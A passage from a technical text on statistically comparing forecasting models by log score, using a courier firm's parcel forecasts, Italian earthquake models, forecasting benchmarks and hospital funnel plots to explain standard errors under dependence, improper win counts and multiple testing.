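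The radon result is twice its standard error, but the formula treats the 919 houses as independent. The uranium level is the same for every house in a county, so the differences between the models' scores are probably correlated within a county. For a claim about counties outside the sample, the number of independent observations is closer to 85, the number of counties.

### When sites share shocks

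A similar problem arises when a storm affects many sites at once. If n sites have score differences of similar size, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ in the same week, the true standard error of the total is larger than the simple one by a factor of

√( 1 + (n − 1) · ρ ).

Nearly all the evidence comes from the firm's 200 city-centre and suburban sites. With n = 200 and ρ = 0.05, the standard error grows by a factor of √10.95, or 3.3, from 19 nats to about 63, and A's lead falls from ten standard errors to three. If the two models were equally good, a test at the 5% level using the simple standard error would find a significant difference 55% of the time.

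A correlation this small is easy to produce. Model B's forecast is too high everywhere, so a storm that keeps customers at home favours model A at every site. If such shared causes accounted for only 15% of the day-to-day variation in the suburban sites' underlying rates, the correlation between two suburban sites would be 0.05. A correlation of that size is also almost impossible to detect in any one pair of sites, because an estimate from 56 days has a standard error of about 0.13.

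Adding more sites does not solve the problem. With ρ = 0.05, 200 sites carry as much information as 18 independent ones, and 2,000 sites carry as much as 19.8. The equivalent number of independent sites can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. Akgun and colleagues call this strong cross-sectional dependence: the variance of the average over units does not shrink to zero as units are added. The variance does shrink if shocks are local and each site is related only to its neighbours. For that case, they give a standard error that includes the covariances between pairs of sites, with less weight on distant pairs. To use it, the analyst must know the distances between sites and choose a cut-off.

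Their applications suggest that strong dependence is common in economic forecasts. They compared growth forecasts by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The OECD's projections for 2007 to 2012 were systematically too high, and the IMF's tended to be too high as well. Subtracting one forecaster's loss from the other's did not remove these common shocks, and the differences were still strongly dependent between countries. The tests showed little difference in accuracy between the two organisations.

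### New periods at the same sites

The remedy for shared shocks is to add up the differences over all sites within each period before estimating any variance:

D(t) = Σ d(s,t), summed over the sites s.

D(t) already reflects any correlation between sites, so the firm need not estimate the 19,900 correlations between pairs of its 200 busier sites. Suppose the weekly sums are 41, 37, 8, −18, 30, 12, 52 and 35 nats, totaling 197. Their standard deviation is 22.6, so the standard error of the total is 22.6 × √8, or 64 nats. With only eight weeks, the 95% interval should use a t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, which gives 197 ± 151, or 46 to 348 nats. The simple standard error would have given an interval of 159 to 235 nats.

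This calculation treats the weeks as independent. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, allows for dependence over time. Its null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero, and its statistic for T periods is

z = √T · D̄ / σ̂, with σ̂² = γ(0) + 2 · ( γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(L) ).

D̄ is the mean of the D(t), and their autocovariance at lag l, γ(l), is the average product of deviations from D̄ that are l periods apart. The standard error of the total is σ̂ · √T. In large samples, the test rejects equal performance at the 5% level when |z| exceeds 1.96.

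The autocovariances can matter as much as the correlations between sites. If the daily sums have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, and the correlation decays geometrically at longer lags, the true standard error is 1.7 times the one calculated as if the days were independent. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 4.4 times as large.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) explains how to choose the number of lags. Under squared error, the errors of an optimal forecast q steps ahead are correlated over at most q − 1 steps, so L = q − 1 is a natural starting point. Day-ahead forecasts then need no lags, and overlapping seven-day forecasts need six. Real forecasts are not optimal, and their differences can stay correlated for longer. If the firm adds more lags, it should multiply γ(l) by the Bartlett weight 1 − l/M for a chosen M and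 stop before lag M, because the estimated variance can be negative without these weights.

In short samples, a threshold of 1.96 leads to too many rejections because σ̂ is uncertain. Coroneo and Iacone describe a correction that estimates the variance from the m slowest cycles in the series and compares z with a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With 56 days and m = 3, the cycles last 56, 28 and about 19 days, and the threshold rises to 2.45.

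No correction makes the test reliable when the differences are very persistent. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple time series model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. The constant forecast was less accurate at short horizons, but its errors were so persistent that the test did not reject equal accuracy. They conclude that it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor one than to show that it beats one nearly as good. When the differences are even more persistent, the test often rejects equal accuracy for forecasts that are equally good.

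The courier firm could easily run into this problem. If parcel volumes grow throughout the heldout period while model B still relies on last year's average, B's shortfall will keep growing. Coroneo and Iacone suggest first applying a unit root test, which checks whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed mean.

A block bootstrap avoids the formula for σ̂. The version that Pohle and colleagues use works as follows:

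1. Choose a block length of about 3 · T^(1/4) periods, with T^(1/4) rounded down. For 56 days this gives 6, and the firm might prefer 7 to keep whole weeks together.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement, from all possible starting days. With a block length of 7 there are 50 starting days, and eight blocks make up a new 56-day period.
3. Keep the scores of all sites together on each drawn day, and compute the total difference.
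4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The standard deviation of the totals is the standard error.

Because the bootstrap resamples all sites for a day together, the resampled data keep the dependence between sites. Pohle and colleagues simulated series of 100 and 400 periods with correlations between the scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and this correlation hardly affected how often their intervals contained the true values. Dependence over time was a bigger problem, because it made the bootstrap underestimate the variance, especially when the series was short and strongly autocorrelated. A standard error from 56 days is therefore more likely to be too small than too large, and the firm should try several block lengths. Intervals meant to hold at many sites at once have to be wider.

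The total difference can be near zero even when each model is clearly better at some sites. If model A leads by 60 nats in the suburbs and trails by 60 in the city centre, the total is zero, but the firm could do better by using each model where it is stronger. Akgun and colleagues give a joint test of whether the average difference is zero in each of G groups of units, which compares its statistic with a chi-square distribution with G degrees of freedom. The groups should be fixed in advance.

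### New sites

To generalise to sites it has not opened, the firm should resample whole sites. It draws 400 sites at random, with replacement, from its 400, keeps all 56 days of each, computes the total difference and repeats. This preserves any dependence between days at the same site. If the sites are independent, multiplying the standard deviation of the 400 site totals by √400 gives nearly the same standard error without resampling. In the radon example, an analyst interested in new counties would resample the 85 counties rather than the 919 houses.

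The method assumes that the existing sites resemble a random sample of the future ones, which may not hold for a firm that opened its best locations first. If the firm plans to open mainly suburban sites, it should resample only its existing suburban sites. With only a few sites, the intervals will be too narrow.

Resampling sites does not capture shared shocks, because every resample covers the same 56 days with the same storms. For new sites in a new period, the firm can combine the variances:

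V = V(sites) + V(periods) − V(simple)

The first two terms both include the variance of the independent noise ε, so the last term subtracts it once. In the firm's example, resampling sites gives a standard error of about 22 nats, the weekly sums give 64 and the simple formula gives 19. The combined standard error is √(22² + 64² − 19²), or 65 nats. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only eight weeks of data, so opening 400 more sites would help much less than waiting another eight weeks.

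### Five models of Italian earthquakes

Brehmer and colleagues' comparison of Italian earthquake forecasts has the same structure, with 8,993 grid cells as sites and 5,514 daily forecasts, each covering seven days. Two of the models, LM and FCM, are versions of a standard model in which every earthquake can trigger others. LG comes from a different family of short-term models. SMA and LRWA are weighted averages of these three. SMA, which Italy's operational forecasting system uses, weights each model by its past likelihood, and LRWA sets the weights by logistic regression.

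| Model | Poisson score (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA | −2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM | −2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA | −2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM | −2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | −3.02 | 0.8465 |

The two scores differ only in which model they rank first. Brehmer and colleagues attribute this to how the scores weight different decisions. Suppose an official takes precautions whenever the expected number of earthquakes exceeds a threshold θ. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score weights each by 1/θ, so low thresholds dominate. LM was outstanding at high thresholds, and LRWA did well at all thresholds. Brehmer and colleagues consider the Poisson score more relevant because real decisions about damaging earthquakes involve very low thresholds.

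To test significance, they summed the Poisson scores over all cells for each day and applied the Diebold-Mariano test with six lags, because forecasts issued up to six days apart overlap. They also report the information gain per earthquake. The overlap does not affect this ratio because it inflates the total lead and the number of earthquakes by the same factor. The last column of the table gives the statistic from the T-test, which the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability has used for such comparisons.

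| Comparison | Lead per seven-day forecast (nats) | Information gain per earthquake (nats) | Diebold-Mariano z | T-test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRWA over LM | 0.018 | 0.053 | 1.17 | 5.3 |
| LM over SMA | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.60 | 4.4 |
| LM over FCM | 0.084 | 0.253 | 1.56 | 11.4 |
| SMA over FCM | 0.064 | 0.192 | 2.46 | 10.6 |
| FCM over LG | 0.224 | 0.672 | 2.83 | 18.9 |

LRWA's lead over LM is not significant (z = 1.17, one-sided p = 0.12). If the lead and the noise stayed as they are, z would reach 1.96 with about 42 years of data, compared with the 15 available.

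LM's lead over FCM is larger than SMA's, but only SMA's is significant. The standard error of the difference from FCM is 0.054 nats per forecast for LM and 0.026 for SMA. SMA is an average that includes FCM, so their scores probably rise and fall together. LM issues the highest expected counts, so it is the worst model in most quiet weeks and often the best in weeks with earthquakes. A few active periods therefore strongly influence its lead.

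Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2010) proposed the T-test in *Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models* as a quick way to compare two models directly. They described it as approximate, because it assumes normality, and as more reliable as the number of earthquakes grows. For N earthquakes, the test statistic is √N times the information gain per earthquake, divided by the standard deviation of log(xA/xB). Here xA and xB are the two models' expected counts in the cell and period of each earthquake.

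Brehmer and colleagues show that the T-test's variance is wrong because it treats earthquakes as independent, although they cluster in space and time, and omits every cell and period without an earthquake. All ten pairs of models differ significantly under the T-test, but seven do under the Diebold-Mariano test.

Both tests were checked on two artificial models that were equally good by design. Each day, the FCM and LG forecasts were randomly assigned, one to each model. In 400 repetitions, the T-test should have given about 20 p-values below 0.05 and about 20 above 0.95, but it gave 85 and 101. The Diebold-Mariano p-values were spread almost evenly, as they should be. When the T-test used only Monday forecasts, which do not overlap, its statistic for LRWA over LM fell from 5.3 to 1.9. It still gave false alarms in the simulation, with 104 and 108 p-values in those ranges.

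The simulation is strong evidence against the T-test but weaker evidence in favor of the Diebold-Mariano test. Because the artificial models swap at random each day, their differences do not persist from one day to the next. Real models can differ in the same direction for months, for example during a long series of aftershocks, and the simulation does not show whether six lags are enough in such periods.

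### Why cross-validation is harder to judge than a heldout set

Many published comparisons have no heldout set and use leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits a model to all observations but one, scores its prediction of that one, and repeats this for every observation. Sivula and colleagues tested how well the paired standard error works with this method. They simulated 2,000 data sets for each of several sizes, from 16 to 1,024 observations, and compared a linear regression with one that had an extra variable. Because they knew how the data were generated, they could compute the true difference in expected score between the fitted models.

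The standard error was too small mainly when the models made similar predictions or the data set was small. If the extra variable had no effect, the errors were strongly skewed, and theory shows that this skew remains even with unlimited data. The cross-validated difference and the true difference were negatively correlated, so the data sets that favoured the larger model tended to be those where it was worse. The choice of model matters little in practice, because the two predict almost equally well.

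Outliers were a more serious problem. When one observation was 20 standard deviations from its usual value, the estimated difference was biased and could have the wrong sign, which a better standard error would not have fixed. Sivula and colleagues advise checking each model for such failures, and improving it if necessary, before comparing models. They consider the standard error less reliable with fewer than about 100 observations, even when the models clearly differ.

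Much of this comes from reusing the data in cross-validation. Every observation helps train the models that predict all the others, so the scores are not independent, and no general unbiased estimate of their variance exists. With a separate test set, the fitted models stay fixed while the test data vary. If the test scores are independent and have finite variance, the usual standard error is sound and the total approaches a normal distribution as test data accumulate. The persistent skew, the negative correlation and the bias from an outlier in the reused data are therefore results about cross-validation, not about the courier firm's design.

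The warning about small samples does apply to the firm, whose sample consists of weeks. Eight weekly sums are a small sample, even though they cover 22,400 counts. Sivula and colleagues make a similar point about grouped data. When each group gets one joint score, how well the standard error works probably depends on the number of groups, not the number of observations.

A heldout standard error also applies only to the models as fitted. If the firm will refit both models every month, it should refit them during the heldout period too, so that the scores include the variation from refitting. Each heldout count then becomes training data for later forecasts. Sivula and colleagues expect the resulting differences between early and late scores to matter little in a long series, but say this needs more research.

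Under either design, the comparison can miss rare large losses. Suppose model A leads by 0.01 nats on ordinary days but trails by 12 nats on one day in a thousand, when a count falls far out in its thin tail. A is then worse by 0.002 nats a day on average. But 61% of 500-day test periods contain no such day, and in those A leads by 5 nats with a standard error of zero. A bootstrap cannot correct this, since it only resamples days in the test period. To partly guard against it, the firm can simulate counts from model B's forecasts, score both models on them and check how much of A's expected loss comes from counts larger than any in the heldout data.

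## Reading a table of site-by-site results

A table of score differences by site can show model B ahead at many of the courier firm's sites even if B is not the better model at any of them. A simplified example shows how many such sites to expect.

Suppose the counts at 200 sites are Poisson, each with a mean of 10 events over the heldout period. Model A correctly forecasts a Poisson mean of 10 at every site, and model B forecasts 11. At a site with y events, A's log-likelihood exceeds B's by 1 − 0.0953 · y nats, so A scores higher at sites with 10 events or fewer and B scores higher at the rest.

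| Events at the site | Expected number of sites | Score difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 13.4 | +0.52 to +1.00 |
| 6 to 10 | 103.2 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| 11 to 15 | 73.6 | −0.05 to −0.43 |
| 16 or more | 9.7 | −0.52 or lower |

A should win about 117 sites and B about 83. The two ends of the sorted list would look much alike, since A's largest lead would be about 0.7 nats and B's 0.8 or 0.9. The sum of the differences in log-likelihood separates the models far better. Its expected value is 9.4 nats and its standard deviation is 4.3, so it favours A with a probability of about 0.99.

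A also wins a majority of the sites about 99% of the time here, but only because its forecast is lower than B's. If B forecast 9 instead of 11, the sum would still favour A about 99% of the time, but A would win only 108 sites on average and would miss a majority 13% of the time. Poisson counts fall below their mean more often than above it, so counting wins favours the lower forecast.

### Counting site wins is not a proper score

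This advantage grows as the counts shrink. Suppose the expected count is 0.1 at every site, and one model forecasts 0.1 while the other forecasts 0.01. At the roughly 90% of sites with no events, the lower forecast scores 0.09 nats higher. At a site with one event, the correct forecast scores 2.21 nats higher. On average, the correct forecast scores 0.14 nats higher per site. Over 200 such sites, the lower forecast scores higher at about 181 of them, but its total is about 28 nats lower.

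A forecast of 0.0999 would win the same 181 sites. So if a forecaster believes the rate is 0.1 and her rival reports 0.1, she wins more sites by reporting any lower number than by reporting her belief. The count of wins is therefore an improper score. Serafini and colleagues found a similar problem in a gambling score for earthquake forecasts, which compares each forecast with the average of all the forecasts. When there are many competitors, a smaller forecast earns a higher reward, so forecasters have an incentive to forecast zero.

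A worse forecast can also win at most sites when counts are high. Suppose the count at each site follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and an altered forecast moves nine tenths of the probability of 16 or more events to the lower counts, in proportion to their probabilities. The altered forecast beats the true distribution by 0.045 nats per site at about 95% of sites, but loses by 2.3 nats per site at the rest. Over 200 sites, it trails by about 14 nats in total.

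Unequal volumes can separate wins from totals even when neither forecast is odd. In this example with five sites, the last column divides the score difference by the average of the two forecasts:

| Site | A's forecast | B's forecast | Count | Score difference (nats) | Difference per expected event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 9 | +0.36 | +0.033 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 21 | +0.17 | +0.008 |
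| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | +0.27 | +0.049 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | +0.21 | +0.024 |
| 5 | 500 | 550 | 560 | −3.37 | −0.006 |
| Total | 543 | 602 | 602 | −2.36 | −0.004 |

Forecast A has the higher heldout log-likelihood at four of the five sites but the lower total, because the fifth site has eleven times the volume of the other four combined.

Islam and Mohammed found that LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, had a lower error than the firm's baseline in 7,443 of 11,516 forecast blocks (65%) in their marketplace data. But when they pooled the errors of all the individual monthly forecasts, LightGBM was significantly worse than the baseline.

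### Wins, ranks and skill scores in forecasting benchmarks

Public benchmarks count wins all the same, over datasets instead of sites. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, compare 21 models on 100 forecasting tasks, such as hourly energy demand and daily retail sales. They report two numbers for each model. The average win rate is the probability that the model has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, where a tie counts as half a win. The skill score is

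S = 1 − exp( (1/R) · Σ log( E(r) / E0(r) ) ).

Here R is the number of tasks, E(r) is the model's error on task r, and E0(r) is the error of a simple baseline that repeats the value from one season earlier. They keep each ratio between 0.01 and 100 to limit the influence of extreme tasks. With log scores, the mean score difference replaces these ratios. For probabilistic forecasts, some of their results were:

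| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% |

FlowState is fourth on wins and sixth on skill, while TabPFN-TS is sixth on wins and fourth on skill. CatBoost wins less often than the statistical ensemble but reduces the error more on average. Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that win rates don't reflect the size of a difference and that they change when new models join the benchmark.

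Average ranks contain the same information as win rates. With M models and no ties, a model in place k on a task beats M − k rivals, so its average rank is M − (M − 1) · W, where W is its win rate. Shchur and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry scores, a form of Elo rating, also give the same order if every model runs every task. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) reports average rank, win rate and Elo, but agreement among them adds little evidence because all three come from the same wins. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the skill score as its main measure, on 37,665 tasks. Its breakdown of the score matters because linear regression had a skill of 49% when the future repeated an event from the history and −7% when it did not.

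The order of two models by average rank can depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B at two of three sites, so their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. Now add models C and D, which rank below both at the two sites where A wins but between B and A at the third. A's average rank becomes (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, while B's stays at (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67, so B is now ahead even though neither model's forecasts have changed.

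Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, replayed 226 updates of four public leaderboards and counted 43 such reversals, in which two top-ten models swapped places although neither model's results had changed. In one update of GIFT-Eval, the leaderboard with the most entries, three new arrivals reversed the order of three older models, whose average ranks went from 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15. These differences are far too small for the benchmark to detect. They estimate that GIFT-Eval's 28 datasets can reliably detect a difference of 6.8 rank places, while neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.91 apart. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 48 times as many datasets.

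Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, advise using a test that involves only the two models being compared, such as the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This removes the influence of other models but doesn't fix the problem with low counts. The sign test counts wins, so at the 200 sites with 0.1 expected events it would favor the forecast of 0.01 by 181 to 19. The signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks on each side. The 181 small leads take ranks 1 to 181, which sum to 16,471, against 3,629 for the 19 large ones. Both tests would favor the wrong forecast with very small p-values.

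Win rates are useful because every win counts the same, so one extreme site cannot decide the result. When Sikder and Pillutla compared pairs of top models on GIFT-Eval by geometric mean error, a single dataset supplied more than half of the variance in 28 of 45 pairs, compared with 3 when they used ranks. A win rate also measures how widespread an advantage is, which matters to the people who run individual sites.

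The firm can group sites by volume, report site wins for each group next to the sum, and compare the wins with the number expected if each model were right. In the 200-site example, A should win about 117 sites if A is right and about 92 if B is right, with a standard deviation of 7. A result of 105 wins would be inconclusive.

### Which sites end up at the extremes

For a given relative error, the noise in a site's summed difference grows with the square root of its volume, so the noise in its difference per event shrinks at the same rate. The standard deviations planned for the courier firm are 14.6 nats at a city-centre site and 0.07 at a village shop, or 0.004 and 0.13 per expected parcel. Sorting by total will therefore put city-centre sites at both ends of the list, while sorting by difference per parcel will put village shops there. In the five-site table, the busiest site also has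 the largest total, and the quietest has the largest difference per event.

Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found that smaller trusts were overrepresented among the best and worst in a ranking of 152 English hospital trusts by death rate, adjusted for patient mix. Trusts with fewer than 65,000 admissions a year made up 45% of the total but 13 of the 20 trusts listed as best or worst. None of the 27 largest trusts was among the 20, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time if size made no difference.

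The statistician Howard Wainer gives an example from American schools. The Gates Foundation spent about $1.7 billion on turning large schools into small ones, partly because small schools were so common among the best performers. Small schools were also unusually common among the worst performers.

Size does not explain every extreme result. Mid Staffordshire, one of the small trusts on the list of worst performers, later became the subject of a public inquiry into very poor care. Tu and Gilthorpe also note that several large trusts had death rates too high for chance to explain, though not high enough to put them on the list.

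### Drawing a funnel plot

A funnel plot shows each site's difference per event together with the variation that chance would produce at its volume. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe the version that hospital audits use. For score differences, the steps are:

1. Put each site's volume V(s) on the horizontal axis, for example the average of the two models' total forecasts. The firm's volumes run from 0.56 to 3,360, so a logarithmic axis works best.
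2. Put the difference per expected event, D(s)/V(s), on the vertical axis.
3. Draw a horizontal line at the target. A target of zero suits the question of which model is better at a site. The overall difference, Σ D(s) / Σ V(s), suits the question of which sites depart from the general pattern.
4. Draw limits at the target ± 1.96 · SD(s)/V(s) and the target ± 3.09 · SD(s)/V(s), where SD(s) is the planned standard deviation of the site's score difference. If the sites do not depart from the target, about 95% of them should fall within the inner limits and 99.8% within the outer ones.

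If counts are Poisson and B is 10% too high everywhere, SD(s)/V(s) is 0.0953/√V(s), which gives the plot its funnel shape. With a daily r of 10, the limits around A's expected lead are as follows, in nats per 1,000 expected parcels:

| Type of site | Volume | Target | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 3,360 | 4.7 | −3.8 to 13.2 | −8.8 to 18.1 |
| Suburb | 280 | 4.7 | −9.0 to 18.4 | −16.9 to 26.2 |
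| Village | 0.56 | 4.7 | −245 to 254 | −389 to 398 |

A village shop with a difference of 100 is unremarkable, while a city-centre site with a difference of 20 deserves a closer look.

The limits for the villages are rough because they assume a normal distribution. Manktelow and Seaton (2012), in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits*, point out that with discrete counts one cannot set the probability of falling outside a limit exactly. A village shop's difference can only be +100 with no parcels, −70 with one, −240 with two, −411 with three, and so on. It can never cross an upper limit, but it crosses the outer lower limit with three parcels or more, which happens at 1.9% of such shops instead of the intended 0.1%. Among 200 village shops, about four would look like alarming failures of model A by chance alone. The firm can simulate the limits for these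 shops or combine the shops into groups, and Pavlou and colleagues mention leaving out units with very few events.

Results from real sites usually scatter more widely than simple limits allow. Pavlou and colleagues describe two corrections, one of which multiplies the variance at every site by a factor φ that the analyst can estimate from the data. A single factor would not suit the courier firm, because a daily r of 10 makes the variance seven times the Poisson value in the city centre, 1.5 times in the suburbs and almost equal to it in the villages. The limits in the table allow for this extra variance separately for each type of site.

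The other correction adds a variance τ² for real differences between sites, which gives limits of

target ± z · √( τ² + (SD(s)/V(s))² ).

These limits stop narrowing at high volumes and run almost parallel, according to *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from REF, the UK's assessment of university research. After the correction, a site outside the limits is unusual even among sites that really do differ. Systematic differences may remain among sites inside the widened limits, as *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* points out for Dutch intensive care units.

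The choice of method affects which sites stand out. Pavlou and colleagues applied three corrected methods to cardiac surgery at 41 hospitals and to a procedure for opening blocked arteries at 88. Together, the methods flagged three hospitals in the first group but agreed on only one, and flagged seven in the second but agreed on only two. Without correction, several more hospitals fell outside the limits.

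### Testing 200 sites at once

If two models were equally good everywhere, tests at the 5% level would show a significant difference at about 10 of 200 sites. In the 200-site example, a site's score difference has a standard deviation of 0.30 nats, so a lead of more than 0.59 nats is significant. The firm would find A significantly better at about six sites, those with 4 events or fewer, and B significantly better at about five, those with 17 or more, although A is right at all 200.

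Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, writes that the dominant practice in meteorology and climatology is to test every point on a map separately and report each significant one without adjustment.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 sites the level becomes 0.00025, and a lead must exceed 3.66 standard deviations, or 1.10 nats, to be significant. In the example, A's lead is at most 1 nat, which occurs when a site has no events, so no data could show A to be significantly better at any single site.

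*Trends in the extremes of environments associated with severe US thunderstorms*, a 2019 study that tested many grid points, rejects such methods as too stringent and uses a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The study defines the false discovery rate as the expected share of false findings among all findings. To keep it below a level q with m tests, sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest i for which

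p(i) ≤ q · i / m,

and call the first i results significant.

Suppose 17 of the firm's 200 sites have p-values below 0.05, and the five smallest are 0.0001, 0.0006, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.0041. With q = 10%, the limits for these five are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025. The fourth p-value is below its limit, and if every larger p-value exceeds its own limit, the procedure selects four sites. Bonferroni would select one. Without correction, the firm would report 17, of which about 10 could be due to chance. In the 200-site example, where no site has much information, the procedure would usually select none.

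The original procedure assumes independent tests, but tests at sites that share storms and holidays are not independent. The thunderstorm study had the same problem and used the procedure anyway because its data resembled the climate data in an earlier study.

One overall test cannot replace the site tests. *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses* describes a study of 3,024 locations in the Northern Hemisphere in which a test for the whole map gave p < 0.001 but did not show which locations had changed. Similarly, a summed score difference that clearly favors A does not show where A is better.

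### Simultaneous confidence bands

Confidence intervals also show how large a difference might be, but 200 separate 95% intervals will miss the true value at about 10 sites. Pohle and colleagues construct bands that contain all the true values at once with a chosen probability. They mostly apply them to skill scores, but the method also works for differences in log scores:

1. Compute each site's mean daily score difference.
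2. Resample blocks of days with all sites together, as in the block bootstrap for the overall difference, and recompute every site's mean in each resample.
3. Take the standard deviation of a site's resampled means as its standard error.
4. Choose one multiplier c for all sites. For a Bonferroni band, c is the normal quantile at 1 − α/(2J), where J is the number of sites and 1 − α the confidence level. For a sup-t band, find the largest deviation from the original mean in each resample, measured in standard errors over all sites, and let c be the 1 − α quantile of these maxima.
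5. Each site's band is its mean difference ± c standard errors.

A Bonferroni band at the 95% level has c = 3.66 for 200 sites and 4.2 for 2,000, compared with 1.96 for a single interval, so the bands widen slowly as sites are added. The sup-t band is narrower when the sites are strongly correlated. But Pohle and colleagues recommend Bonferroni for data over time, because the bootstrap underestimates standard errors and Bonferroni's extra width partly makes up for this. In their simulations with 400 scores and 400 periods, 90% Bonferroni bands worked very well when dependence over time was weak. With a correlation of 0.6 from one period to the next, the bands contained all the true values only about 80% of the time.

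With only 56 days, the firm's bands would probably be too narrow as well. The method also fails at village shops where the estimated standard error is zero, so the firm should use it for city-centre and suburban sites and for groups of villages.

Their weather example compares two sets of temperature forecasts for 2022 at 35,200 grid points over Europe. One set came from Pangu-Weather, an AI model, combined with a statistical method that turns its single forecasts into distributions. The other came from the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On average across the grid points, the AI-based forecasts were significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead and significantly worse beyond about 150 hours.

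On the map, the gains were largest on coasts and in mountains, and the bands were wider over the sea than over land. The improvement was not significant at a substantial fraction of grid points, because the band there included negative skill. Pohle and colleagues treat the map as exploratory because it has far more points than their simulations did, and more points than forecast dates.

Breaking down a total can also reveal a difference that the total hides. In one economic example, letting a model's parameters change over time improved probabilistic forecasts by 6.2% overall, with a 90% interval from −2.3% to 14.7%. One quarter ahead, the improvement was about 15%, and its band, from 5.6% to 23.8%, stayed above zero even though it covered eight horizons at once.

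### When one site is significant and another is not

Suppose model A leads by 2.1 nats a week at one site and by 1.4 at another, each with a standard error of 1. The first lead is significant at the 5% level and the second is not. But the two leads differ by only 0.7 nats, half the standard error of that difference (√2, or about 1.41). The results give no reason to think that A's advantage differs between the sites.

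Comparing the two intervals by eye can lead to the opposite error, missing a difference between sites. Leads of 3.0 and −0.2, again with standard errors of 1, have 95% intervals of 1.0 to 5.0 and −2.2 to 1.8. The intervals overlap, yet the difference of 3.2 nats is 2.3 times its standard error. Pohle and colleagues warn against this common mistake. To claim that two sites differ, the firm has to test the difference itself.

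Even that test is unreliable if the firm picks the two sites from the ends of a sorted list. In the 200-site example, a site with 4 events and a site with 17 differ by 1.24 nats, or 2.9 standard errors, although the expected difference is the same at both. There are 19,900 pairs of sites to choose from. A better check uses all the sites at once:

Q = Σ ( D(s) − V(s) · d )² / SD(s)²,

where d is the overall difference per expected event. If the sites are independent and all share the same expected difference per event, Q should be about one less than the number of sites. For 200 sites that is 199, with a standard deviation of about 20, so a value of 300 would be strong evidence that the sites differ.

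A value of Q near 199 would not show that the sites are alike. Suppose the true mean is 10 at 100 sites, where A is right, and 11 at the other 100, where B is right. The two models would be almost exactly level overall, and the difference between the sites would raise Q by only about 5 on average, which is far too little to notice. Anyone who used such a table to choose a model for each site would be close to guessing.

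## Finding out why one model scores higher

The courier firm can't tell from a lead of 197 nats whether model A's holiday and weather data are useful or model B has a fault that one line of code would fix. Four checks help to find out. One is whether a few counts decide the result, and it should come first because such counts distort the other three. The others compare the level of the forecasts with their allocation among sites, the means with the spread, and the forecasts with the outcomes.

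### Leads that depend on a few counts

The firm should recompute the total difference without the site that has the largest difference in either direction, then without the day with the largest difference, then without the ten counts that got the lowest log score from either model. Each time, it must leave out the same counts for both models. Leaving out only A's worst counts would bias the comparison in A's favor.

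In the firm's example, where B's means are 10% too high everywhere, leaving out the data that most favour A changes little. A day at a city-centre site adds at most 0.82 nats to A's lead, so any ten counts account for at most about 8 of the 197 nats. The site that most favours A should account for about 6. Leaving out A's best week, a harsher test than leaving out a day, lowers the lead to 145 nats, or from 3.1 standard errors to 2.6.

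When counts are sparse, a single count can account for a model's entire advantage. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Alim (2026) compared a neural network with a linear model on weekly earthquake counts in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. Once the linear model had a separate intercept for each map cell, the network's remaining advantage was 3.4% of the deviance, a measure of misfit based on the log-likelihood. All of it came from one of the 4,420 counts, for one cell in one week, and without that count the network was 0.7% worse. A neural network's result can also depend on the random seed used in training, so the firm should retrain with several seeds. Five of the six effects in an earlier version of Alim's results, which relied on one seed, later changed sign.

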